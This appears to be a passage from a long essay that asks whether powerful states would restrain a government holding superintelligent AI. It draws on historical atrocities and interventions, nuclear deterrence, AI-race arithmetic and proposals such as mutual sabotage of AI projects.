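Rulers also differ from experimental volunteers in that they have competed for their positions. In *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue that people with strongly manipulative, narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits are more likely than others to seek and gain power. They point to Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and worry that advanced AI could give such a person lasting control.

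The biographies are persuasive about those three men, but none of them took a personality test, and biographers can easily read malevolence back into the life of a mass murderer. A 2019 meta-analysis by Karen Landay and colleagues found a smaller effect in ordinary workplaces, where people with psychopathic tendencies were only slightly more likely to become leaders.

A small advantage for malevolent people can matter if it applies at every promotion. Suppose that 1 percent of people are highly malevolent, and that they are one and a half times as likely as anyone else to win each of five promotions. They would then hold about 7 percent of the top positions. If each of ten successive rulers had a 7 percent chance of being malevolent, the chance that at least one was malevolent would be about 52 percent. These inputs are invented. Free elections and a watchful party might well reduce or reverse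 the advantage, while coups and civil wars probably increase it because they reward people who are willing to kill.

This evidence applies to superintelligent AI more readily than the experiments do, because the first people to control it will have risen through existing governments and companies. Controlling it would also be a greater prize than any previous office, which could attract more ruthless people. Althaus and Baumann propose tests for malevolence that are hard to fake. AI might help develop them, but they would have to be in use before a malevolent ruler took office, because afterwards he could refuse to take one.

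## Have powerful states restrained one another?

Even if power would not make a ruler kinder, other governments might be able to stop him. People who make Reply 5 often have the Cold War in mind, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and neither attacked. That is reasonable evidence that states can keep one another from starting wars, but much weaker evidence that they can keep one another from killing their own people, who made up most of the victims of Stalin and Mao.

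### Balancing and deterrence

Balance-of-power theory holds that states tend to resist any state that becomes strong enough to dominate them. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that this happens even if nobody wants a balance. No world government protects states from one another, so each has to look after its own survival by arming itself or finding allies.

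Suppose state A has 40 units of military strength, and its rivals have 25, 20 and 15. Together the rivals have 60 and can stop A. But if the strongest rival stays out, the other two have only 35, and A can defeat them first and the strongest later. Each rival would also prefer the others to do the fighting, which is roughly how Britain, France and the Soviet Union behaved towards Hitler in the 1930s. If A had 60 units and its rivals had 40 in total, they would lose even if they all fought together.

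Deterrence can work between states of unequal power, because the defender only has to make the attacker expect to lose more than he would gain. If an attacker expects to gain 10 from a war and would lose 100 from retaliation, he should hold back whenever he thinks the chance of retaliation is above 10 percent. The defender needs weapons that would survive a surprise attack, and the attacker has to believe the defender would use them.

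States have a mixed record of balancing against stronger powers. In 2007 William Wohlforth and eight other scholars published a study of eight international systems spanning more than 2,000 years, and found no general tendency towards balance. In ancient China, the state of Qin conquered its last six major rivals in about a decade, partly because they failed to combine against it. Rome conquered its rivals around the Mediterranean in much the same way. The strongest evidence for balancing comes from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Napoleon and later Germany.

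The period since 1945 looks better. Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that conquerors used to eliminate whole states fairly often, but have hardly done so since the Second World War. Nuclear-armed great powers have also not fought a full-scale war with one another. If full-scale wars between great powers broke out at random about once every 40 years, the chance of none in the 81 years since 1945 would be about 13 percent (e^(−81/40)). The long peace could therefore be luck, but deterrence probably contributed to it.

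### Borders and people

Saddam Hussein's Iraq shows how differently states can react to aggression abroad and killing at home. In 1988 his forces killed between 50,000 and 100,000 Kurds in northern Iraq, by Human Rights Watch's estimate, some of them with poison gas. No foreign government used force to stop him, and the United States had been helping him in his war against Iran. When he invaded Kuwait in August 1990, a coalition of more than thirty countries drove his forces out within seven months.

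The coalition's members had good reasons of their own to treat the two crimes differently. The conquest of Kuwait made Saddam more dangerous to other states because it gave him more oil and put his army on the Saudi border, while killing Kurds did not increase the threat to them. Balance-of-power theory explains the response to Kuwait well, but gives no reason to expect a response to the massacre of the Kurds.

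American, British and French forces protected the Kurds in 1991, after Saddam Hussein lost the Gulf War and crushed a Kurdish uprising. They created a safe area in northern Iraq and kept Iraqi aircraft away. But by then more than a million Kurds had fled towards Turkey and Iran, and Turkey, an American ally, did not want them. Saddam also crushed a Shia uprising in the south, and American troops who were still nearby did not stop him.

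Restraining aggression can still save people indirectly. German Jews made up only about 3 percent of the Jews killed in the Holocaust, and most of the others lived in countries that Germany or its allies invaded or controlled. If other states had stopped Hitler from expanding, he could not have reached most of his victims. Such restraint does not protect people already living under a ruler who wants to kill them.

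### Three invasions that stopped a regime's killing

In March 1971 Pakistan's army attacked supporters of independence in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. Estimates of the death toll are unreliable. Tufts University's *Bangladesh* gives a best estimate of up to 500,000, extrapolated from births and deaths in one rural area, while other sources claim as many as 3 million. About 10 million people fled to India.

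India had trained and armed Bengali fighters for months before it began a full intervention on December 3. The Pakistani army in the east surrendered on December 16, two days after a pro-Pakistani militia had rounded up and murdered professors, writers and doctors in Dhaka. Bass (2016) concludes that the bloodshed did not stop until India won.

Many Indians sympathized with the refugees from East Pakistan in 1971, but their government also wanted to send the refugees home and had a chance to split Pakistan, its main rival, in two. After the war, India let its Pakistani prisoners go home. Using Indian archives, Bass shows that India and Bangladesh gave up on trying Pakistani soldiers for war crimes because they cared more about peace with Pakistan.

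Vietnam left the Khmer Rouge alone for most of the time they were killing Cambodians. Fighting began along the border in 1977, after Khmer Rouge attacks, and grew into large battles by early 1978. Vietnam invaded on Christmas Day that year and took Phnom Penh within two weeks. It acted mainly to remove a hostile government, though Tufts University's *Introducing the case studies* credits the invasion with ending the mass killing.

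Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, detested Idi Amin and had sheltered Milton Obote, whom Amin had overthrown. But the Tanzanian army did not march on Uganda's capital until Amin had ruled for eight years and his troops had seized part of Tanzania. Tufts University's *Uganda* reports that the campaign began as an attempt to recover that land and ended with Amin's overthrow in April 1979. Estimates of the deaths under Amin range from 100,000 to 500,000.

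Ugandans were not much safer afterwards. Obote returned to power, and his army fought a brutal war against rebels in which both sides killed civilians. Tufts University cites estimates of 100,000 to 200,000 deaths under his second government and one as high as 500,000, so as many people may have died during it as under Amin.

In all three cases, a neighbor invaded because the killing, or the regime responsible for it, had become a problem for the neighbor. The invaders also faced armies they could beat. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's powerful friends did not fight for it.

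### Killings that nobody stopped

During the famine of 1932 and 1933, the Soviet government exported grain and denied that anyone was starving. German and Italian consuls reported the deaths to their governments. In September 1933 Norway's prime minister, Johan Ludwig Mowinckel, raised the famine at the League of Nations. The League passed the matter to the Red Cross, and the Soviet government refused the Red Cross's help. Two months later the United States recognized the Soviet government for the first time. The League admitted the Soviet Union in 1934.

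Foreign governments knew less about the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward. Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery, a British hero of the Second World War, visited China in 1960 and 1961 and reported no large-scale famine. Better information would probably not have led to an invasion, because the United States had fought China to a stalemate in Korea a few years earlier. Outsiders could have offered food, but Mao's government was still exporting it.

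Rwanda had a weak army, and the United Nations already had about 2,500 peacekeepers there when the genocide began in April 1994. After Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew its troops and the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270. The government that was organizing the killing held one of the Council's rotating seats throughout. Between 500,000 and 800,000 people died before the Tutsi-led rebels won. Powerful states were unable to invade China, but they could have done more in Rwanda and chose not to.

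The speed of the killing also limited what intervention could achieve. In *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention* (2001), Alan Kuperman calculated that a large American force, sent once the Rwandan genocide was obvious from outside, could have saved about 125,000 Tutsis, a quarter of those he thinks died. His assumptions about what Washington knew, and when, are open to dispute. But when a government can kill several thousand people a day, even a short delay in intervening gives it time to kill a large number.

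Nazi Germany lost to the largest alliance in history, which had formed because Germany kept invading other countries. Browning estimates that at least three quarters of the Holocaust's eventual victims were still alive in March 1942, and that at least three quarters were dead eleven months later. Germany did not surrender for another two years. The Allies knew about the extermination by December 1942, when they publicly condemned it, but they still had to defeat the German army before they could reach the camps.

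### How often outsiders make a difference

These famous cases could be unrepresentative. *How very massive atrocities end* (Conley and Hazlett, 2021) examined all 43 atrocities since 1945 in which governments or other armed groups killed at least 50,000 civilians. In 16 cases, the killers achieved what they set out to do. In 11, they were defeated militarily, and in the other 16 they stayed in power but switched to methods that didn't rely on mass killing. Armed foreign intervention was the main cause of the ending in only four cases, or about 9 percent. Neutral peacekeepers did not end any of them.

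The World Peace Foundation's *New Dataset and Typology* reports that campaigns in which the killers achieved their aims lasted 3.9 years on average, compared with 7.3 for the others.

The changes of method give Reply 5 some support, because foreign governments often encouraged them through diplomacy or economic pressure. Such changes have also become more common in recent decades, while fewer killers have achieved their aims. Foreign pressure did not cause all 16 changes, but even if it had, outsiders would have been the main cause of 20 of the 43 endings, fewer than half.

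Bellamy (2015), in *When states go bad*, similarly concludes that about half of the episodes of killing by states since 1945 ended only when the killers decided to stop, usually because they had got what they wanted.

Neither study can count atrocities that rulers decided against because they feared sanctions or invasion. Conley and Hazlett also leave out any massacre that outsiders stopped before it reached 50,000 deaths. The true amount of restraint is therefore higher than these figures suggest, but nobody knows how much higher.

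Intervention might also save lives without ending an atrocity. In 2005 Krain published a statistical study of how foreign military action affected the severity of genocides and politicides under way between 1955 and 1997. According to ScienceBlog's *direct military interventions can slow or stop genocide*, intervention against the killers made the killing less likely to escalate and more likely to decline. In a typical case, even one intervening state or organization had a measurable effect, and each additional one helped. Impartial intervention did not seem to work.

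*Managing Threat, Cost, and Incentive to Kill* (Kathman and Wood, 2011) uses data from 1955 to 2005 to compare the short-term and long-term effects of outside intervention on mass killing. Killing tended to rise soon after outsiders intervened. The paper suggests that this is because the killers are not yet convinced the outsiders will stay, and may try to finish the killing. In the long term, impartial interventions were the most effective at reducing it.

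A made-up example shows why the difference in timing matters. Suppose a government is killing 5,000 people a month and would continue for 20 months, for a total of 100,000 deaths. Foreign troops arrive, and the killing rises to 8,000 a month for four months, then falls to 1,000 a month for the remaining 16. The total is 48,000. But if the troops leave after four months and the killing returns to its old rate, the total is 112,000, which is 12,000 more than if they had never intervened.

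The studies disagree about impartiality, perhaps partly because they follow cases over time in different ways. A more basic problem is that governments choose where to intervene. Intervention will look more effective than it would be elsewhere if they pick wars they expect to win, and less effective if they go only where the killing is worst.

Criticism from abroad may help reduce government killing in some cases. A 2020 study by Michael Broache and Kate Cronin-Furman, summarized by the War Prevention Initiative, measured international criticism by counting Amnesty International's reports and press releases. More criticism was associated with less severe killing when governments targeted political opponents, but not when they targeted people for their ethnic identity.

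### When rivalry makes things worse

Rival states often fail to help victims, and rivalry can also give a government a reason to kill. In *Interstate rivalry, genocide, and politicide*, Uzonyi (2018) examined every country in every year from 1955 to 2011 and found that states with a foreign rival were more likely to commit genocide or politicide. He argues that military tension makes governments treat dissent as more dangerous, and that rivalry leads to the wars in which mass killing often occurs.

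Hong and Kim (2019), in *How do external territorial threats affect mass killing?*, criticize his method for counting years in which killing was already under way, which can give a ten-year massacre ten times as much influence on the result as a one-year massacre. They looked only at when killing began, and found that threats to a country's territory raised the risk only if its leaders already had an ideology that excluded part of the population. Such leaders are quick to see a minority as helping the enemy.

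The Ottoman government's destruction of the Armenians fits this pattern. Its leaders were losing ground to Russia in the First World War and claimed that Armenians would help the invaders. In May 1915 Britain, France and Russia warned that they would hold Ottoman officials personally responsible. They were already at war with the Ottoman Empire, so they had little left to threaten it with, and the deportations and massacres continued.

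Vietnam's conflict with the Khmer Rouge eventually saved many Cambodians, but it first led to the deaths of others. Tufts University cites the historian Ben Kiernan's judgment that the worst slaughter came in the regime's last six months, in areas bordering Vietnam. The Vietnam War had also helped create the conditions in which the Khmer Rouge took power. According to Tufts, the war's spread into Cambodia aggravated and radicalized the country's political disputes.

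Rivals also protect killers who are useful to them. In 1971 the United States backed Pakistan because it feared that an Indian victory would help the Soviet Union. Origins' *The Bangladesh Liberation War* reports that the Nixon administration sent the aircraft carrier *Enterprise* to the Bay of Bengal to deter India from intervening. After Vietnam drove out the Khmer Rouge, China invaded northern Vietnam in retaliation. China, the United States and most Western countries went on backing the Khmer Rouge, who kept Cambodia's seat at the United Nations for years.

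Indonesia's treatment of East Timor changed when Indonesia lost this kind of protection. Indonesia invaded the territory in 1975, and at least 100,000 people died as a result of the conflict and occupation, many from hunger in the first few years. The United States valued Indonesia as an anti-communist ally and kept supplying it with weapons. In 1999, after the Cold War, Indonesian soldiers and their militias attacked the East Timorese for voting for independence. This time the United States cut military ties, lenders threatened to withhold money, and within weeks Indonesia let in an Australian-led force. The end of the Cold War was not the only difference, since the Indonesian government was also weaker and less dictatorial by then.

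The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto any UN Security Council decision to use force, which lets them protect themselves and their allies. In 2011 the Council authorized force to protect civilians in Libya. The war ended with rebels killing Muammar Gaddafi, the country's ruler (*How Mass Atrocities End*, Fletcher Forum). Russia complained that NATO had used the resolution to overthrow a government, and vetoed more than a dozen resolutions on Syria over the next decade. Over 400,000 people died in roughly the first five years of Syria's war, according to Kydd's *Subsidizing Rebels, Taxing Atrocities* (2017).

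A veto can also work against a government that commits atrocities. In December 1971 the Soviet Union vetoed calls for a ceasefire that would have stopped India's army before it reached Dhaka. Moscow was protecting an ally in this case too, but that ally was fighting the Pakistani army, which was killing civilians.

Nuclear deterrence makes it harder for states to stop one another from abusing their own people, because the weapons that protect a country from conquest also protect its government from foreign intervention. No country was going to invade the Soviet Union in the 1970s to free its political prisoners. As deterrence between two states grows stronger, each is less able to use its army to influence what happens inside the other.

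Rivalry has sometimes improved how governments treat their own people. In *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000), the legal historian Mary Dudziak shows that American officials worried about how racial segregation looked abroad. In 1952 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that segregation was giving the Soviet Union material for propaganda. Wars have also made governments more dependent on their soldiers and taxpayers, though AI might end that dependence.

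### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. This monopoly is the closest precedent for one state holding a dominant new technology, and the United States did not use it to conquer anyone. Some optimists take this as evidence that a decent government could be trusted with superintelligent AI.

The American nuclear monopoly was less useful than it sounds. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. None was ready to drop, because each took a team of 39 men about two days to assemble, and only about 30 bombers could carry them. President Truman was shocked when officials told him in April 1947 how few bombs there were.

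In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of bombing 70 Soviet cities. They expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The Soviet Union had just survived a war that killed about 27 million of its people, and the officers did not expect it to surrender. They also did not expect its army to lose the ability to advance into western Europe and the Middle East.

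The Soviet army could have retaliated by invading western Europe. It had nearly 3 million men in 1948, while the American armed forces had shrunk from 12 million in 1945 to about 1.5 million. American voters had demanded these cuts, and in January 1946 thousands of American soldiers stationed abroad had demonstrated to be sent home. To conquer and occupy the Soviet Union, a president would have had to call back most of the discharged troops.

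Goodwill probably mattered as well. In August 1945, after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered the military not to drop any more atomic bombs without his permission, and told his cabinet that he could not bear to wipe out another 100,000 people. In 1948 he told advisers that the bomb was not like other weapons because it killed women and children. But he had let his forces use it on two cities, and conquest was so impractical that it did not take strong scruples to keep him from attempting it.

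The mid-1950s were a somewhat better test. By 1955 the United States had more than ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, along with bombers that could deliver them. Some officers argued for attacking before the Soviets caught up, but President Eisenhower's government formally rejected preventive war in 1954. It did so partly on moral grounds and partly for fear of retaliation, since the Soviet Union could by then have destroyed cities in western Europe and perhaps some in America.

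In both periods, the American government answered to voters, Congress and allies. No dictator has held such a monopoly, so we cannot infer from the American example what Stalin would have done with one.

In June 1946 the United States offered to destroy its atomic bombs once a system of international control was working. Bernard Baruch, a financier and Truman's delegate, presented the plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to reactors, and would inspect every country. States that broke the rules would face punishment that no veto could block.

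The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and agree on controls later, which would have ended the American advantage before the Americans knew whether inspection worked. It also refused to give up its veto over punishment for violations. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviets to stop their own program and admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs. The UN commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement. Stalin had already begun a crash program to build a bomb, so he may never have intended to accept any plan.

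Even with its nuclear monopoly, the United States could do little about how Stalin treated the people he ruled. It did not prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948. Inside the Soviet Union, a million or more people died in a famine in 1946 and 1947 while the government again exported grain. The number of prisoners in the labor camps and colonies rose to about 2.5 million by the early 1950s.

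## Would states still restrain one another with superintelligent AI?

The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years but could not dictate to Stalin. A monopoly on superintelligent AI could be much shorter and still matter more, because AI may be able to speed up its own development, which an atomic bomb cannot do. Reply 5 fails if the leading state gets far enough ahead to overpower all its rivals combined. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage.

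### How a small lead could grow

Suppose two countries are developing AI whose capability doubles every four months, and one country is six months ahead. The leader's AI is then about 2.8 times as capable as its rival's (2^(6/4)), and the ratio stays the same as long as both keep up that pace.

Then the leader's AI becomes good enough to do the work of AI researchers, and its capability begins to double every month. The rival reaches the same point six months later. By then the leader's AI has doubled in capability six times, so it is 64 times as capable as the rival's (2^6). The lead is still six months, but the gap in capability is much larger than before.

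The pace might also keep rising. If the first doubling took a month and each later one took 20 percent less time than the one before, any number of doublings would fit into five months (1/(1 − 0.8)). The leader would reach the limits of its chips and electricity before the rival had automated its research. But once those limits stopped the leader from improving, a rival on the same path would catch up six months later.

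In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney describes how the country leading in AI could use such a gap to interfere with its rivals' AI projects while it built up an economic, then an industrial and finally a military advantage. He does not think a country wins by reaching some threshold a week before its rivals. If a rival's AI always stays nearly as good, the leading country never gets a decisive advantage.

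The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a system 64 times as good at AI research would not give its owner 64 times as many missiles. An AI might design an excellent drone swarm, but people or robots would still have to build the factories, and an army would have to learn to use the drones. If that took two years, a six-month lead in software might be gone before it produced any new weapons.

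### Defeating a nuclear-armed rival

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a prediction that the only country to have superintelligence could be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors to the Aztecs". The comparison understates the Spanish's other advantages, including tens of thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic. It also leaves out the possibility of retaliation, since the Aztecs had no way to destroy Spanish cities.

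Fearon thinks nuclear weapons have made the relative power of two states much less important. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and 2 percent of China's, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. He compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which size and strength counted. He likens conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

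If he is right, no general advantage in capability, whether 2.8 to 1 or 64 to 1, would be enough to defeat a nuclear-armed rival. The leader would have to destroy the rival's warheads before launch or intercept them in flight. Suppose the rival has 300 warheads and the leader has the same independent chance of stopping each one.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Warheads expected to get through | Chance that none gets through |
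|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | almost zero |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

A surprise attack that destroyed 99 percent of the warheads, followed by a defense that intercepted 90 percent of the rest, would stop 99.9 percent of them in total, as in that row of the table. The attacking state would still have about a one in four chance of losing at least one city. In reality the failures would not be independent, since one overlooked submarine can carry many warheads. Fearon adds that nobody could rehearse such an attack, so even a superintelligent AI would struggle to estimate its chance of success.

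The rival could also respond by adding decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks, moving submarines into large inland lakes, or smuggling small bombs into the leader's cities. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses. Fearon doubts that anything short of near-universal mind control would defeat all these measures. He accepts that an arms race to restore deterrence would bring its own dangers.

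Delaney also thinks an early superintelligence would find it hard to disarm a nuclear power, and that an attempt might leave dozens of warheads working. He distinguishes being able to win from being able to win with negligible losses, since a government might have an excellent chance of defeating China and still be unwilling to lose Los Angeles.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues, less reassuringly, that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and that people guessing how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans would defeat them. If one state did gain a decisive advantage, relations between states would change from anarchy, where no authority stands above them, to hierarchy, where one state rules the others.

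The gorilla comparison is a fair reply to anyone certain that deterrence would survive, but it doesn't show that a disarming strike is likely, because it would apply equally to any claim about what a superintelligence could do. The paper's stronger point is that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so two governments could disagree about which was ahead and both expect to win a war. Even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make a government quick to launch in a crisis.

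Fearon's case is persuasive for the first years after one country pulls ahead, when its rivals would still have working weapons and time to adapt. It is much weaker for most countries, because only nine have nuclear weapons and Fearon accepts that AI could help an army take territory from a state that has none. A country with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally would have little to bid in his auction.

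### Stealing the lead

A lead may also be hard to keep, because a trained AI model is a set of files that a spy or hacker can copy. If the rival in the example stole each new model a month after the leader finished it, the leader's advantage would fall from a factor of 64 to a factor of 2. Even the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program to build the atomic bomb, leaked to the Soviet Union.

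China might prefer this to racing. Karl Mueller, also writing for Perry World House, suggests that China's leaders could let the Americans build advanced AI first, steal the results and expect to put them to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control what a private American company had built.

However, a stolen model needs chips to run on. Delaney notes that China has fewer chips, so it might fall behind even with identical models. A country with a fifth as many chips could run roughly a fifth as many copies, and would have less computing power to develop the next model. A country relying on theft would also have to keep stealing models well into the period of rapid progress, when the leader would have the most reason to stop it and the best AI to help.

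When espionage preserves a balance of power between states, it does so by giving a second government superintelligent AI. This may protect the second government from the first, but it does little to protect the second government's own people from their rulers.

### The trap in racing

Some Americans conclude that the United States must build superintelligent AI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a country that races could lose, provoke a war or lose control of its own AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) build on a similar warning to argue that the case for racing defeats itself. That case assumes that the first superintelligent AI would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions and ask what would follow.

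The earliest danger is war. If China believed that an American project would soon neutralize China's nuclear deterrent, it would have reason to attack the data centers and chip plants before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the war limited.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to escape this danger:

- China might not understand what was at stake. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no race to win.
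- The United States might hide its progress. But the project would need enormous data centers, which satellites can see.
- China might hold back because it expected to win. But then the race would be close, and the Americans would have no spare time to spend on safety.

Espionage does not solve the problem either, because the United States gains no lasting lead if China can steal the research, and China has more reason to attack if it cannot.

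A government that got past this danger would still have to control its AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that only a very rapid jump in capability is likely to produce a decisive advantage, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. A rapid jump also gives engineers the least time to notice that their methods of control have stopped working. And since the AI is assumed to be able to defeat every army on Earth, its makers could not stop it by force.

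An AI that could defeat China's army could probably defeat the American army too. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well as over foreign ones. Katzke and Futerman conclude that liberal democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of those few people. Racing makes this worse because a legislature has little chance to supervise a fast, secret project.

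This last step matters most for Reply 5, but it needs the extra premise that superintelligent AI could also do police work, surveillance and persuasion. Since the 1940s, American presidents have commanded nuclear weapons that could destroy any foreign army, but those weapons have been useless for arresting senators or rigging elections. Without the extra abilities, superintelligent AI would be no more dangerous at home. The premise is reasonable, and it makes the danger depend on who can give the AI orders. A country whose courts and legislature shared command of the AI could have a decisive advantage abroad without having a dictator.

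Fearon comes to a similar view, though he doubts that AI will bring godlike powers. He says that if it could, racing to acquire them would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with them.

The step to war is the least certain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that many policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research. It also finds little public sign that China is racing. But governments have taken great risks before to stop a rival from gaining an advantage, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

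### How much trust would restraint need?

Katzke and Futerman think both countries would do best to hold back. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their table appears to print these last two figures the wrong way round.)

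If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, it can expect 10*p* points from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing. It does better by holding back whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

The result depends heavily on assigning a value of 0 to being at a rival's mercy. Katzke and Futerman themselves assume that governments regard this as close to the worst thing that can happen. If it were worth −50 instead, the country would need to be about 86 percent confident that its rival was keeping the agreement. Fear of losing makes an agreement more valuable, but it also makes governments demand better evidence that the other side is keeping it.

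### Threatening a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states could preserve a balance of power without much trust by sabotaging the AI projects of any rival that made an aggressive bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and model it on mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. But nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack, while MAIM would have to stop a project before it did any harm.

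Delaney breaks the argument into three steps, using China and the United States as his example, and gives his own estimate for each:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | about 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war | about 60% |

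Multiplying these probabilities gives roughly a 25 percent chance that the threat works. They are one person's judgments, not the output of a model. The six months in the middle row would be just enough to cancel the lead in the earlier example.

China could begin with cyberattacks on data centers, then move to secret sabotage, such as paying criminals to cut power lines. More violent steps include assassinations of leading researchers, missile strikes and, at the extreme, a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would wreck electronics across the country. Delaney thinks these are much less likely, because the United States might retaliate.

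A common objection is that a country developing AI could add computing power so gradually that it never crossed a clear line and no particular month seemed worth a war. Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a member shot it down, yet Russia is more cautious than it would be if no member ever fired.

A harder objection to answer is that such limits may not have time to form. Miles Brundage, in another chapter for Perry World House, notes that the nuclear balance became somewhat stable only after years of diplomacy, military contacts and strategic thinking. The balance of AI capabilities could change in weeks or months. Governments would have to learn one another's limits while advances in the technology kept making those limits outdated.

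The United States might also try to reassure China by promising not to overthrow its government. It could even train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. Delaney doubts that this would bind the United States, because a country with a decisive advantage would no longer face the pressures that normally make states keep promises. China would be relying on American benevolence in the third sense, which lasts even when nobody can punish its absence, and few governments would accept relying on a rival in this way.

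Under MAIM, countries would build data centers far from cities so that sabotage wouldn't kill many people. They would also leave their cybersecurity weaker than it could be, so that rivals could see what they were doing and interfere without using missiles. But weaker security may also let in terrorists and criminals.

MAIM is meant to protect governments from one another, so even if it worked perfectly, a ruler could keep his research within the agreed limits and use the AI he already had to persecute his own people. Other states would have no more reason to bomb his data centers over that than they had to invade Iraq over its persecution of the Kurds.

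### Letting a minority switch AI off

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy is a more ambitious version of the same idea. An international organization would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips at a few monitored sites, develop AI there and watch how members used it. A minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could vote to shut down dangerous systems. As a last resort, a country with suitable missiles could destroy a site by itself, so the sites would again be far from cities.

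This would work in the opposite way to the veto at the UN Security Council, because a large minority could switch off a state's AI and no great power could block the shutdown to protect an ally. If members agreed that using AI to organize a massacre was grounds for a shutdown, the proposal would also restrain governments at home, which MAIM does not do.

But governments that persecute their own citizens would have strong reasons to reject that rule. They might also form a blocking group of their own. A 30 percent minority of dictatorships could switch off the AI that ran a democracy's hospitals and defenses, or threaten to do so unless the democracy stopped criticizing them.

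The organization would also have to know where the chips were, but that knowledge might become less useful as software improved. Suppose better software multiplied what the same chips could do by nine every year. A hidden cluster with 1 percent of the chips initially needed for a dangerous project would be large enough in just over two years.

Getting the leading countries to join would be harder still. They would have to hand over most of their best chips while they were ahead, much as the United States would have had to give up its bombs under the Baruch Plan. The proposal relies partly on threats from other states to persuade them, but those threats could cause the confrontation the proposal is supposed to prevent.

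### Several governments that nobody can invade

If Fearon is right, or if threats of sabotage work, the world could end up with several governments that have superintelligent AI and cannot conquer one another. People who make Reply 5 would usually count that as a success, but it could be worse than the present for those living under the worst of these governments. India, Vietnam and Tanzania could not have beaten an army run by superintelligent AI. Refugees also helped bring India into its war, and automated border controls might prevent anyone from leaving.

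The balance would still spread the risk. Suppose five such governments each rule a fifth of humanity, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. The chance that at least one does is about 41 percent, but the chance that all five do is one in 100,000. If a single government with the same risk ruled everyone, the chance that all of humanity lived under tyranny would be 10 percent. The average share of people under tyranny is a tenth in both cases, so the balance would make it very likely that some people remained free but would not reduce the expected number of victims.

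This calculation relies on a weak assumption, that each government's risk of becoming a tyranny is independent of the others'. Competing governments would face the same pressure to automate their armies and dispense with slow legislatures, and they could buy or steal the same surveillance systems. If one became a tyranny, the others might well follow soon after.

### A government with no rivals

In a 2006 essay, Bostrom defined a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to prevent any threat to its supremacy. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could choose to impose a singleton, and governments could also create one by agreement.

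A singleton could end arms races and wars between states. It would also have no foreign enemies, so it could not persecute people for supposedly helping them. Uzonyi found that states with foreign rivals are more likely to commit genocide, which suggests that having no such rivals could save lives. But Bostrom worries that if a singleton went bad, all of civilization would go bad with it.

The economist Bryan Caplan is more alarmed. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he argues that totalitarian governments have been vulnerable partly because freer countries gave people somewhere to flee and showed officials how badly their own system was doing. Totalitarian governments have also softened when rulers such as Stalin and Mao died. A world government would leave no freer countries, and AI might let a dead ruler's policies continue unchanged.

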